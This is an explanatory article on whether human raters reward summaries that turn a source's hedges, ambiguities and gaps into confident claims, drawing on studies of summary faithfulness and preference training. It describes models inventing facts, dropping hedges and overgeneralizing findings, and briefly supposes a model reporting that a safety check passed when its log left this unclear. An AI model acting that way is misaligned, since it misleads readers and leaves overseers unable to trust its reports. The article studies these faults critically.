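# Do Human Raters Reward Summaries That Settle What the Source Leaves Open?

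## What it means for a summary to settle an open point

The source text behind a summary often leaves something undecided. A summary can leave the point open, or it can settle it by stating one reading as fact. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now summarize texts such as news stories and medical reports, and the companies that build them train them partly on ratings from people paid to pick the better outputs. If raters prefer definite summaries, a model trained on their ratings may learn to write more of them, whether or not the source supports them. Researchers have found evidence both for and against this.

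Take an invented source, two sentences long:

> Dana said the launch might have to wait after the test results. No date was set.

A cautious summary would be "Dana said the launch may have to wait after the test results; no date yet." It is barely shorter than the source, but everything in it comes from the source. Most editors would call "Dana postponed the launch because the tests failed" a better sentence. It is about half as long, has a person doing something, and gives a reason.

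The summary also settles three things. *Might* has become *did*, which turns a possibility Dana mentioned into a decision Dana made. *After* has become *because*, which turns a sequence in time into a cause. And *results* have become a *failure*, although nothing in the source shows how the tests went. All three changes may be true, but a reader couldn't learn that from the source. An open point is something a source leaves undecided, and an unsupported reading is a statement that settles an open point without enough support in the source.

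### Four kinds of open point

The launch source is short, but it has room for an ambiguous word, a hedge, an implication and a piece of missing information.

The ambiguous word is *after*, which can mark sequence alone or hint at a cause. The phrase "after the test results" can also modify either the waiting or Dana's saying so. People easily mistake sequence for cause (the post hoc fallacy), and language models have done it too. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024), researchers trained versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model family, on statements about the order of events, then asked them about causes. Every version inferred a causal link more often than the one-in-three rate of random guessing, and the larger versions did so more. Further training fixed the error, so the result is poor evidence about today's models, but it shows that a model can infer a cause from the order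 of events alone.

A hedge is wording that marks uncertainty, such as "may", "suggests" or "I think". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a report in which a radiologist wrote that extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone might come from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, among other possible explanations. A small language model, asked to paraphrase, attributed the space to the disease. To measure such shifts, Belem and colleagues assume that every text expresses a degree of certainty *c* between 0 and 1, and calculate *c*(output) − *c*(source). Zero means the rewrite expresses the same certainty as the original, and a positive number means it expresses more. Replacing "might have to wait" with "postponed" would score well above zero.

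Some hedges are more likely than others to be lost when a text is shortened. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that compressed transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos mainly lost the hesitations of ordinary talk. Formal expressions of uncertainty became somewhat more common, but not enough to make up for the loss. Dana's "might have to" is typical of speech, so it is the kind of hedge more likely to be lost.

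An implication is something a speaker conveys without stating it. The philosopher H. P. Grice was the first to study implications systematically, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry opens with a standard example. Alan asks whether Barb is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers, "I have to work." Barb means no without saying it, and could still add, "But I might be able to leave early." A useful test for an implication is whether the speaker could take it back like this without contradiction. A reader of the launch source will probably suppose that the results were bad, but Dana could consistently go on, "The results were fine, but the review takes a week." So the source at most implies a bad result.

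Someone who chooses a weak statement often implies that the stronger one is not known, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a common form of implication. Dana's *might* suggests that nobody has decided yet. The summary "Dana postponed the launch" therefore adds a fact and also removes what Dana probably meant to convey.

Models are good at picking up implications, which is part of the difficulty. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) describe a chat in which Greg calls Betsy "honey" and the two argue over who will fetch Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son", though nothing in the chat confirms it. The researchers call this a circumstantial inference, a plausible conclusion drawn from indirect clues and stated as fact. They think such inferences can be reasonable in everyday conversation,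 where people leave out what both sides already know. They are more concerned about a summary of a doctor's appointment that turns talk of blood sugar into a diagnosis of diabetes.

Missing information is the most obvious kind of open point. The launch has no date, and a summary with the words "until next month" would supply one. Older summarizers made blatant additions of this kind. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) includes an example in which the source said of the basketball player Lamar Odom, "His condition is unknown," and the summary reported that he had been found dead in a helicopter crash. In an example from *Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen and colleagues, 2022), police had described some tablets as "as yet unidentified", and the summary identified them as ecstasy.

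King and colleagues also have an explanation, which matters for everything that follows because no rater appears in it. Their summarizer had learned by imitating the one-sentence summaries that stand at the head of BBC articles. In a sample of 43 such summaries about football signings, 88% gave the player's position, often when the article itself did not. A model that aims at the likeliest text then weighs two probabilities: that of its best guess at the position, and that of a summary with no position at all. Under a simplifying assumption that King and colleagues spell out, it will state the guess whenever

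P(best guess) > P(no mention).

Summaries of signings omit the player's position only about 12% of the time, so a summarizer can choose to guess a position even when the guess is much less than 50% likely to be right. Given an article about the signing of striker Brian Graham, the summarizer wrote "midfielder Scott Graham".

A point is open only if the source leaves it undecided, but a summary can also create ambiguity where the source has none. In *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 96 model-written summaries of amateur short stories and asked why readers disagreed about whether particular claims were faithful. In some cases the summary used a word that only partly matched the story's, assumed a small detail, or skipped a step in a chain of causes. In others it made explicit what the story had only implied or had deliberately left ambiguous, as when "strange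 figures" became aliens. This last group settles an open point most fully, and it was the smallest of the four. Loose wording was the largest. Readers also disagreed about summaries written by people. Three annotators agreed on 76% of the claims in summaries by graduate students and 73% of those in summaries by models, which was not a significant difference.

### Faithful, factual, entailed

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) call a summary faithful if its source supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true of the world, whatever the source contains. In one of their examples, a summary correctly placed a London mayoral election in 2016, but the BBC article it summarized never gave the year, so the date was factual but not faithful.

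A summary can also be faithful without being factual, as when it accurately summarizes a false document. Under the grading instructions in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a model fails if it quietly corrects or softens a false claim in its source, and passes if it repeats the claim at full strength. However, the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers take the source as the standard of fact, in which case "faithful" and "factual" mean the same thing.

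Unfaithful content can contradict the source or add to it. "Dana ruled out any delay" contradicts the launch source. "Dana postponed the launch because the tests failed" adds to it, since all of it could be true alongside everything Dana said. Most unsupported readings are additions, which are harder to spot than contradictions because a reader who checks the summary against the source finds no conflict.

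The technical terms for this distinction have changed meaning. Maynez and colleagues (2020) called an error intrinsic if it misused material from the source and extrinsic if it brought in material from outside. Later surveys such as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) use "intrinsic" only for content that contradicts the source and "extrinsic" for content that nobody can verify from it. The launch summary is intrinsic in the 2020 sense, because it builds its story from the source's own launch, tests and Dana, but extrinsic in the later sense, because it contradicts nothing in the source. The words "contradicts" and "adds" are less likely to be misunderstood.

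Researchers have long disagreed about whether an unsupported reading is always a fault. In the 2020 study, three annotators each read 500 BBC articles with five one-sentence summaries per article, four by neural summarizers of the day and one by BBC journalists. They marked unsupported content in more than 70% of the summaries from every system and in 77% of the journalists' sentences. The journalists mostly added background they knew. The models, which had learned from sentences like these, also added background, but over 90% of their additions from outside the article were wrong. Maynez and colleagues nonetheless accepted additions that are true and improve a summary.

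How much support is enough depends on what entailment means. In the strict sense, one text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The launch source entails that Dana talked about the launch, but not that the launch is late. People who build language software have often used a looser test. The guidelines for NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), a contest at the US standards institute, count a statement as entailed if a typical human reader would infer that it is most likely true. "The results were bad" might well pass that test, although "Dana postponed the launch" still would not.

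Researchers who score summaries today tend to apply strict standards. Under the instructions in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails it, and doubtful sentences count as unfaithful. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) devotes six checklist questions to certainty, including whether a summary presents a hypothesis as an established fact.

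Some cases remain hard to judge even under strict rules. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, also require entailment, but they add a category for summary sentences that careful readers could fairly judge either way. Their list of causes includes hypothetical events presented as facts, missing qualifications, and causal links that the source does not state, which nearly describes the launch summary. Professional linguists judged 770 sentences from meeting summaries and agreed only modestly on which were ambiguous, scoring about 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two experts then reviewed the answers and settled them, and the final count of ambiguous sentences was 131, or 17%. This uncertainty about what counts as an unsupported reading also affects any figure for how often raters reward such readings.

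### From ratings to training data

A rater is a person paid to judge model outputs. In a pairwise comparison the rater sees a source with two summaries, A and B, and picks the better one. To turn many such choices into scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each summary has a hidden score *r*, and that only the gap between two scores matters:

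P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

When the scores are equal, A wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The formula can also be used to work out the difference in scores from raters' choices. If raters chose "Dana postponed the launch because the tests failed" over the cautious version 55 times in 100, the score of the chosen 55% version would be about 0.2 higher. The formula doesn't account for why raters chose a summary. One might like the shorter sentence, another might like having an explanation, and a third might not notice that the source doesn't mention failure, but all three choices are recorded as the same win.

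Training on these choices comes late in a model's development. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous amount of it, then learns to imitate example outputs in supervised fine-tuning. Developers separately build a reward model, which takes a source and a summary and returns a score. They adjust it until its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. In preference training, the model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of summary more likely (some methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly). Raters don't need to read these new summaries. Any preferences the reward model has learned from the raters, including a slight one for definite statements, now influence the training, and experiments are needed to measure how much that can enlarge a small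 bias.

### Two claims, and why they matter

People often treat the two claims examined here as one. The first is that raters, shown one summary that keeps an open point open and another that settles it with an unsupported reading, choose the unsupported reading more often than not. The second is that a model trained on raters' choices produces more unsupported readings than it did before.

Either could be true without the other. Raters might prefer unsupported readings, but if few comparisons in a given dataset depend on that preference, the reward model would have little to learn it from. Or raters might not care about certainty and simply like short summaries. The launch summary with the invented failure has eight words and the cautious one has fifteen, so training for brevity alone could remove *might*. Belem and colleagues also note that leaving out hedges may shorten a text.

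A good test of the claim about raters has to compare summaries of similar length and polish. A test of the claim about training has to compare the same model before and after preference training. The summarizer that invented a midfielder had no such training, so a high rate of unsupported readings in a trained model does not by itself show that the training caused them.

This matters in practice because people use summaries for material they are not going to read. A manager who gets "Dana postponed the launch because the tests failed" has no reason to ask Dana whether the launch is off, and may go looking for whoever broke the tests. The cautious summary would have prompted the manager to ask. Belem and colleagues point out that in the radiology case, a clinician who relied on the paraphrase could start treating a lung disease too early.

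A summary can also move away from the original in stages. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, one language model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. A model that works from abstracts may therefore overstate the findings even if it summarizes the abstract accurately. Someone who oversees an AI system by reading a model's summary of its work is in the same position as the manager. If the log leaves it unclear whether a safety check ran, and the model writes that the check passed, that person will not go and look.

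## How often model summaries do this, and when it is an error

Models summarize some kinds of text much more faithfully than others. Ferracane and colleagues cite research showing that, by 2023, GPT models were making errors in fewer than 5% of their news summaries. When they had GPT-4 summarize everyday conversations, about 23% of its summaries contained something the conversation did not support.

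### Conversations

The short, everyday conversations came from SAMSum, whose chats linguists wrote, and DialogSum, which draws on real speech. GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model from 2023, summarized them from a prompt that asked only for a summary. Two linguists who work as fact-checkers then marked every phrase that conflicted with the dialogue or lacked evidence in it. Their instructions allowed common knowledge and logical inferences, but guesses about family ties, such as calling Johnny "their son", still counted as errors.

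A third linguist, one of the researchers, sorted the marked phrases by type. About 38% of the two models' errors were circumstantial inferences, compared with 1% for BART, an older and smaller summarizer trained on example summaries. BART made more errors than GPT-4, but its errors were cruder, and over half were logical errors such as a wrong verb or a mistaken "not". The 23% and 38% figures suggest that something like one GPT-4 summary in ten contained a circumstantial inference, though this is only a rough estimate because the 38% pools the errors of both models.

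Plausible errors are also harder for software to catch. Ferracane and colleagues scored automatic detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages a detector's success on faithful summaries with its success on unfaithful ones, so that guessing scores 50%. Four established metrics, two based on answering questions about the text and two on entailment, scored between 40% and 50% on the GPT-4 and Alpaca summaries. Asking ChatGPT whether a summary was consistent with its source worked better, scoring 73% on the older models' summaries but only 60% on the newer ones.

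The best detector used a separate prompt for each type of error, including one that defined circumstantial inference. ChatGPT then rated the support for each suspect phrase from 1 to 5, and the detector kept only phrases that scored below 5. With a few worked examples in the prompts, the detector reached 70% on the newer summaries. Locating the exact words was much harder, and the same method scored 33 on a measure where 100 means a perfect match with the linguists' markings.

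*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models newer than GPT-4 and Alpaca, including GPT-5, on 1,800 conversations of six kinds. The "daily life" conversations come from SAMSum and DialogSum, so that part of the study is close to a retest. Another model split each summary into single facts and checked each fact against the conversation. The conversations supported 93.1% of the facts in GPT-5's daily-life summaries. The 28 models ranged from 88.7% to 93.9%, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored highest.

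Nearly all the models were least faithful on these chats, even though they were the shortest of the six kinds of text. GPT-5 scored 98.2% on meetings, whose transcripts were almost fifty times as long. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower scores on chats to the open-ended, informal talk, which would make sense if friends leave more unsaid than colleagues in a meeting. Longer reasoning before answering didn't help. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, scored 93.9% across all six kinds, against 95.3% for the version that answers directly.

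The 93.1% score is a share of facts and the 23% error rate is a share of summaries, so the two can't be compared directly. If each summary contained ten facts, and each fact had an independent 6.9% chance of being unsupported, about half of the summaries would contain at least one unsupported fact. Errors probably cluster in certain summaries, which would lower that share. The checking model also makes mistakes (its balanced accuracy against human verdicts was 87%), so some of the 6.9% may be false alarms. It is therefore hard to tell whether GPT-5 is better or worse than GPT-4 was. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested side by side show little sign of progress, with GPT-5 scoring 96.4% and GPT-4o 96.3% over all six kinds of conversation.

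A stricter definition of error produces a much higher rate. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had experienced annotators check 192 summaries of conversations between people and AI assistants, all written by Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model. The annotators found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of the summaries. The definition of hallucination includes swapping the order of two remarks and adding a reason for something a speaker said. In one illustration, a person asks for a steak recipe and the summary adds that they were "probably" hungry, which counts as an error despite the "probably".

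Ramnath and colleagues also looked for summaries that present what a speaker said as fact, and found them in 20.8% of cases. For example, if an assistant says it is looking up a recipe, the summary should not state that it looked one up, because it may not have. They left this error out of the 70.3% because they considered it acceptable when little is at stake, though not in a bank's record of a call with a client.

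Medical summaries show the problem too. *Faithful by Design* (2026) scored summaries of clinical trials on six qualities, and they did worst on avoiding unsupported claims. All three models tested, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, regularly made claims with no basis in the trial record. Summaries for patients tended to do slightly worse, perhaps because putting a trial into plain language takes more inference.

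### Science without its limits

Every trial leaves open whether its result holds for people who were not in it. In one trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, for example, both of the weekly doses tested controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The patients were young people with type 2 diabetes, some of them on other treatments. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

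That example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The sources were 200 abstracts from leading journals, half of them medical, and 100 full medical articles. Coders counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of three things:

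- made a claim about a whole category without a word like "many" or a percentage (linguists call such claims generics, as in "children like sweets");
- put a result in the present tense;
- recommended an action.

Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts, but the difference varied widely by model. The odds ratio was about 2.6 for GPT-4 Turbo, 9 for ChatGPT-4o and 39 for Llama 3.3 70B. Summaries from GPT-3.5 Turbo and all three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

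Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion, compared with 89 of Llama's 100 summaries, about four and a half times as many. The published odds ratio of 39 is much larger because it compares odds, meaning the number of texts with a feature divided by the number without it. The odds rose from 20/80 to 89/11, a 32-fold increase, and the figure of 39 comes from a statistical model that also adjusts for settings such as the prompt.

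For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new studies for other doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This benchmark is demanding, since university press offices have more reason to exaggerate and human-written summaries contain ambiguous claims too. The comparison also left out Claude, which had stayed closest to the abstracts.

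In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human summaries kept an advantage over those of five leading models. The advantage grew when the researchers used newly written human summaries, which were unlikely to be in any model's training data. However, this advantage is not necessarily in faithfulness.

Asking for accuracy seemed to make broad conclusions more common. When models were told not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with a plain request. With the plain request, DeepSeek produced 26 more broad conclusions than the 100 medical abstracts contained, and with the accuracy request it produced 67 more. For ChatGPT-4o the excess rose from 45 to 60, but for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it fell from 11 to 4. The combined effect only just passed the study's threshold for significance (p = 0.020, against a limit of 0.025), so it is weaker evidence than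 DeepSeek's increase suggests.

The method also counts some fairly innocent changes. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the breadth of each summary with that of its source and did not judge whether the broader claim was justified. In one of their examples, an abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats, and the summary put this in the present tense. Many editors would accept that. Scientists also write this way, and 54% of the 200 abstracts already had a broad conclusion. The dulaglutide summary is more worrying because a doctor could act on it.

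Belem and colleagues provide a partial check on newer models rather than a replication, because they measured how certain a text sounds and mostly used single sentences. They asked models to rewrite scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*, and used GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether the certainty had changed. Its judgments matched the average human verdict more closely than a typical individual's did. Gemini 3.5 Flash made the finding sound more certain in 50% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 32% and GPT-5.4 in 15%. GPT-5.4 made findings sound less certain about twice as often as it made them sound more certain.

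But most of them did, and differences in length did not fully explain it. In another test, five smaller or older models worked with whole abstracts, which is closer to ordinary summarizing. They raised the certainty of 11% to 23% of the claims, at least three times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues treat these figures as provisional because they have not yet checked them properly against human judgments.

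Belem and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the advice in Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 study. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarizing science, but in the news task Claude models raised certainty more often than GPT models of similar rank. They also recommended a low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, because the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero increased distortion in every model they tried.

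Prompts even had the opposite effect. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, the share of news rewrites with altered certainty fell from 64% to 42%. The instruction about certainty brought increases and decreases roughly into balance, but models still made both kinds of change. The results may differ because these prompts named what to keep, while the earlier one only forbade inaccuracy. A prompt that works for one set of models and one task may fail for another.

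Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that human raters taught models to overgeneralize by rewarding confident answers, but they did not test this. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models rated scientific generics higher than laypeople or scientists did, so models may instead overuse generics because they overestimate how credible such statements are. A third possibility is that models learned the habits of science journalism from their training text.

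### When filling a gap is fair

These counts treat unsupported additions as errors, but Ferracane and colleagues defend some of the circumstantial inferences they counted. They start from Grice's maxim of quantity, which holds that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Greg, for example, doesn't tell Betsy that Johnny is their son, because she already knows. A good summarizer adds that fact for someone who reads only the summary.

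An addition can also be true. Cao, Dong and Cheung make this point in the title of a 2022 paper, *Hallucinated but Factual!*, and professional summarizers routinely add true background. On this permissive view, a summary should be judged by whether it gives its reader a correct picture, and "their son" probably does.

On the strict view, faithfulness to the source is the only test. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study of hallucination across many tasks, counts an unfaithful statement as hallucinated "even if factually correct". The best argument for this rule is that readers can't tell which statements the model inferred without going back to the source, which a summary is meant to spare them. For example, GPT-4's summary states in one sentence, with equal confidence, that Greg has to work late, which Greg wrote in the chat, and that Johnny is the couple's son, which GPT-4 inferred.

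Research methods can hide how much the choice between these views matters. *HALoGEN* examined 100 hallucinated statements by hand and discarded cases where it was ambiguous whether the source entailed the statement. The two views are most likely to disagree on those cases.

The family example is close to the best case for the permissive view, since the clues are strong and little harm follows if Johnny turns out to be a stepson. In a second example from the same study, Cameron tells Peyton, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home," and so can't bring a video game that Peyton wants. The summary said Peyton was Cameron's daughter. Ferracane and colleagues find this plausible too, but "honey" was a sign of a partner in Greg's chat, and here it is treated as a sign of a child. Peyton could just as well be Cameron's wife and want the video game for herself. Grice's maxim explains why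 neither of them mentions the relationship, but the summarizer still has to guess what it is.

The blood-sugar example has the same structure. A doctor and a patient who have managed diabetes together for years don't need to name it, so the maxim of quantity again supports the inference that the patient has diabetes. But people also discuss blood sugar because of a pregnancy, a course of steroids or a family history, and a wrong inference is more serious here than in the previous example.

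A little arithmetic shows how much that cost matters. Suppose a correct addition is worth *b* to the reader, a wrong one costs *c*, and the addition has a probability *p* of being right. On average it helps only if

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

If a wrong guess does as much harm as a right one does good, the summarizer should guess only when it is more than 50% sure. That threshold rises to 95% if a false diagnosis does 19 times as much harm as a true one does good. The summarizer that invented a midfielder used a rule that didn't depend on *c*. It guessed whenever its best guess was more probable than saying nothing.

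A summarizer can also mark its guess. "They discussed blood sugar; the patient may have diabetes" gives the next doctor most of the benefit and shows them what to check. "Johnny, apparently their son" adds only one word. Both versions satisfy the argument about readers, because the reader can see which part is inference. Ramnath and colleagues would still count a marked guess as an error, at least where it supplies a speaker's reason, but that is a stricter standard than the argument about readers requires.

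A more basic limit of the permissive view is that it applies only to things speakers leave out because they both know them. As far as the source shows, nobody had made a decision about the launch, so Dana had none to leave out. The dulaglutide trial result covers 26 weeks because that is how long the researchers had measured. In cases like these, a summarizer has no shared knowledge to restore. Most of the hedges and limits that summaries dropped in the science studies are of this kind, so Grice's maxim does little to excuse dropping them.

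Contested terms are harder still, because there may be no correct reading. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, discuss an American insurance dispute that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT what the word ordinarily means. It answered that a trampoline can be part of landscaping, but gave the opposite answer under other prompts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity collapse" for cases like this, where a term has several legitimate readings and a model settles on one, bypassing the people who would normally debate its meaning.

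A summary can resolve an ambiguity with less warning than an answer to a direct question like Newsom's. If a model summarized the insurance policy and wrote that it covers trampolines, it would have taken a side in the dispute behind the lawsuit. Neither permissive defense applies, because the insurer and the customer had no shared understanding for the model to restore, and nothing made the addition true or false until a court ruled.

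People often settle ambiguous terms too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ in three ways: the same model may settle a term for a huge number of users, people tend to treat its answer as final, and they usually have no one to appeal to. A judge who decides what "landscaping" means has to give reasons, and another court can reject them.

Some ambiguity is deliberate. Diplomats write ambiguous clauses so that states with different interests can sign the same text. A summary that gives only one reading of such a clause would misreport what the states agreed to, even if that reading is the most natural one.

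Gur-Arieh and colleagues object only to some choices of meaning, since a model often has to pick one to be useful. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often models settle an ambiguity that matters. They describe one remedy from content moderation, in which a model judges the same post under several paraphrases of a policy, and the case goes to a person if the verdicts differ. A summarizer could use a similar check to find the points it should leave open, but the check would miss any contested term that the model settles the same way every time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that such agreement can make a term look less contested than it is.

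## The case that raters reward the confident reading

Peters and Chin-Yee suspected that raters had taught models to overgeneralize by rewarding confident answers. The argument behind that suspicion has three premises:

1. Checking a statement against its source takes effort, while judging whether it reads clearly takes almost none.
2. A summary that settles an open point looks clearer and more complete than one that leaves it open.
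3. Confident wording makes errors harder to notice.

If all three are true, the settled summary should win more comparisons than it would if every rater checked it against the source. A rater working through a queue of pairs can see at a glance that "Dana postponed the launch because the tests failed" is a tidy sentence. To mark it down, the rater has to go back and notice that the source doesn't mention a failure.

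In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) takes the argument much further, claiming that raters penalize any admission of uncertainty. Confident fabrication would then follow from the structure of preference training, in which "truth carries no gradient". The essay is philosophical and adds no new ratings. It cites OpenAI's 2020 work on summary comparisons for its key claim about raters.

Winning more often than it should is not the same as winning most of the time. Suppose that raters who miss the problem choose the settled summary 55% of the time, that raters who notice it choose the settled summary 20% of the time, and that a share *d* of raters notice. Then

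P(settled wins) = 0.55(1 − *d*) + 0.20*d*.

If every rater noticed, the settled summary would win 20% of comparisons. If half noticed, it would win about 38%, nearly twice as many but still a minority. It would win more than half only if fewer than one rater in seven noticed. These percentages are invented, but they show that the three premises could all be true while raters still chose the faithful summary more often than not.

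### Whether raters go back to the source

Researchers can test how much raters use a source by having them score summaries without it. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) had crowd workers score summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles from 1 to 5. In one task, they saw only the summaries and scored them by preference. In another, they also had the article and judged whether each summary covered its important points. Across 12 summarizers, the average scores from the two tasks had a correlation of 0.926, where 1 would be perfect, so having the article hardly changed which systems scored highest.

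The researchers looked more closely at four workers who had each scored around 20 examples. A worker's scores with the article correlated more strongly with the same worker's scores without it (0.40) than with other workers' scores with the article (0.19).

A match this close suggests that first impressions strongly influenced the ratings, because nobody can tell what a summary has left out without reading the original. It doesn't prove that the workers ignored the article. A summary that seems informative on its own may also cover the article well, and the workers were asked to rate coverage, not faithfulness.

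*Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied a related task, in which annotators corrected annotations that an AI had suggested. It reports a weak tendency among annotators to save work by flagging fewer errors than there were. Paying the top performers extra made no meaningful difference.

### Whether a settled summary looks better

There is little direct evidence for the second premise. Raters do seem to like summaries that look complete, if looking complete means containing more. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, systems that wrote longer summaries got higher scores. The correlation between length and score was 0.83 when raters didn't see the article and 0.88 when they did.

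But settling a point lengthens a summary when it adds a diagnosis or a family tie, and shortens it when it drops a hedge. A rater who likes length would choose the cautious launch summary, which is longer. The premise may therefore hold for additions but not for dropped hedges.

A language model used as a judge also preferred more detailed summaries. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) trained a summarizer for factual consistency and had ChatGPT-4o-mini compare its output with that of other systems. The judge preferred summaries from a model trained to imitate human examples and from one trained on human preferences. When the researchers asked it for reasons, they found that the preferred summaries contained excessive detail, while their own summarizer had left out details it might get wrong. However, a model's preferences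 are weak evidence of people's, and its stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

People may also fail to notice differences in certainty. Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two texts communicated more certainty, and the answers agreed only weakly (about 0.25, where 1 is perfect). This partly supports the argument and partly weakens it, because a rater who doesn't notice that a hedge is gone won't object, but also has no reason to prefer the version without it.

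*Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, a recent comparison of human and model summaries, goes against the argument's conclusion. Its crowd raters gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 slightly higher marks than human writers for coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points out of 5, but gave the human summaries higher marks for informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points. When they then ranked the summaries overall, the human ones beat each of five leading models in 66% to 90% of comparisons, so smoother writing did not earn a higher ranking. However, these raters had scored faithfulness separately, which may have made them weigh it more than an ordinary rater would.

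### An experiment on tone and errors

The third premise has the most direct evidence. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard*, gave models three kinds of task: summarizing a news article, writing a product description from a specification, and answering a how-to question. Their first experiment used 900 outputs from four models of the time and from the datasets' human-written references. One group of crowd workers scored the outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A separate group marked ten kinds of error, including refusing a reasonable request, getting a fact wrong, and misrepresenting or changing information in the request (inconsistency).

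A request for a news summary includes the article, so inconsistency is close to unfaithfulness. But a checker could pass an unsupported reading that adds to the source without contradicting it, such as the invented test failure.

Hosking and colleagues had one group of raters check for errors and another give overall scores, because looking for errors can change how a person judges quality. They confirmed this by also asking the error checkers for overall scores, which tracked the errors more closely than the other group's scores did.

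To estimate what each error cost, they fitted a regression of the form

quality = *a* − *w*₁*e*₁ − *w*₂*e*₂ − … − *w*₁₀*e*₁₀,

where each *e* records whether the checkers marked a given error and each *w* is the number of points an output loses for it. The method, called lasso regression, sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Six of the ten errors kept a weight. Refusal cost the most, while factual errors and inconsistency cost much less. They did cost something, so these raters were not indifferent to truth in the way DeVilling's version of the argument requires.

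A small weight could mean that raters saw the errors and didn't mind, or that they didn't see them. It could also mean that the error checkers missed many, since mislabeled outputs make errors seem to affect quality scores less than they do. The pay suggests that neither group spent long on each pair. Workers received £0.30 to score a pair of outputs for quality and £0.60 to check a pair for errors, and median pay was more than £13 an hour. At that rate, a typical quality rater spent under a minute and a half on a prompt and two outputs. A typical error checker, who was told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, spent under three minutes.

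In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added instructions to the models' prompts. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", another to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", and two more asked for complex or simple language. One group of workers then scored the 1,500 outputs for quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. None of them saw the instructions. The researchers checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. They left refusals out of the comparison because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

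| Hidden instruction | Inconsistent, per crowd | Inconsistent, per researchers | Factually wrong, per crowd | Factually wrong, per researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the instruction became more assertive, the crowd marked fewer errors and the researchers found more. The crowd marked inconsistency at 58% of the researchers' rate under the cautious instruction, 33% with no instruction and 13% under the assertive one.

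With those shares as rough values of *d* in the earlier formula, the settled summary would win about 35% of comparisons when the tone is cautious, 43% when it is neutral and 50% when it is assertive. Tone alone would therefore turn a clear loss into a tie. Quality raters may notice errors even less often, since nobody told them to look for any.

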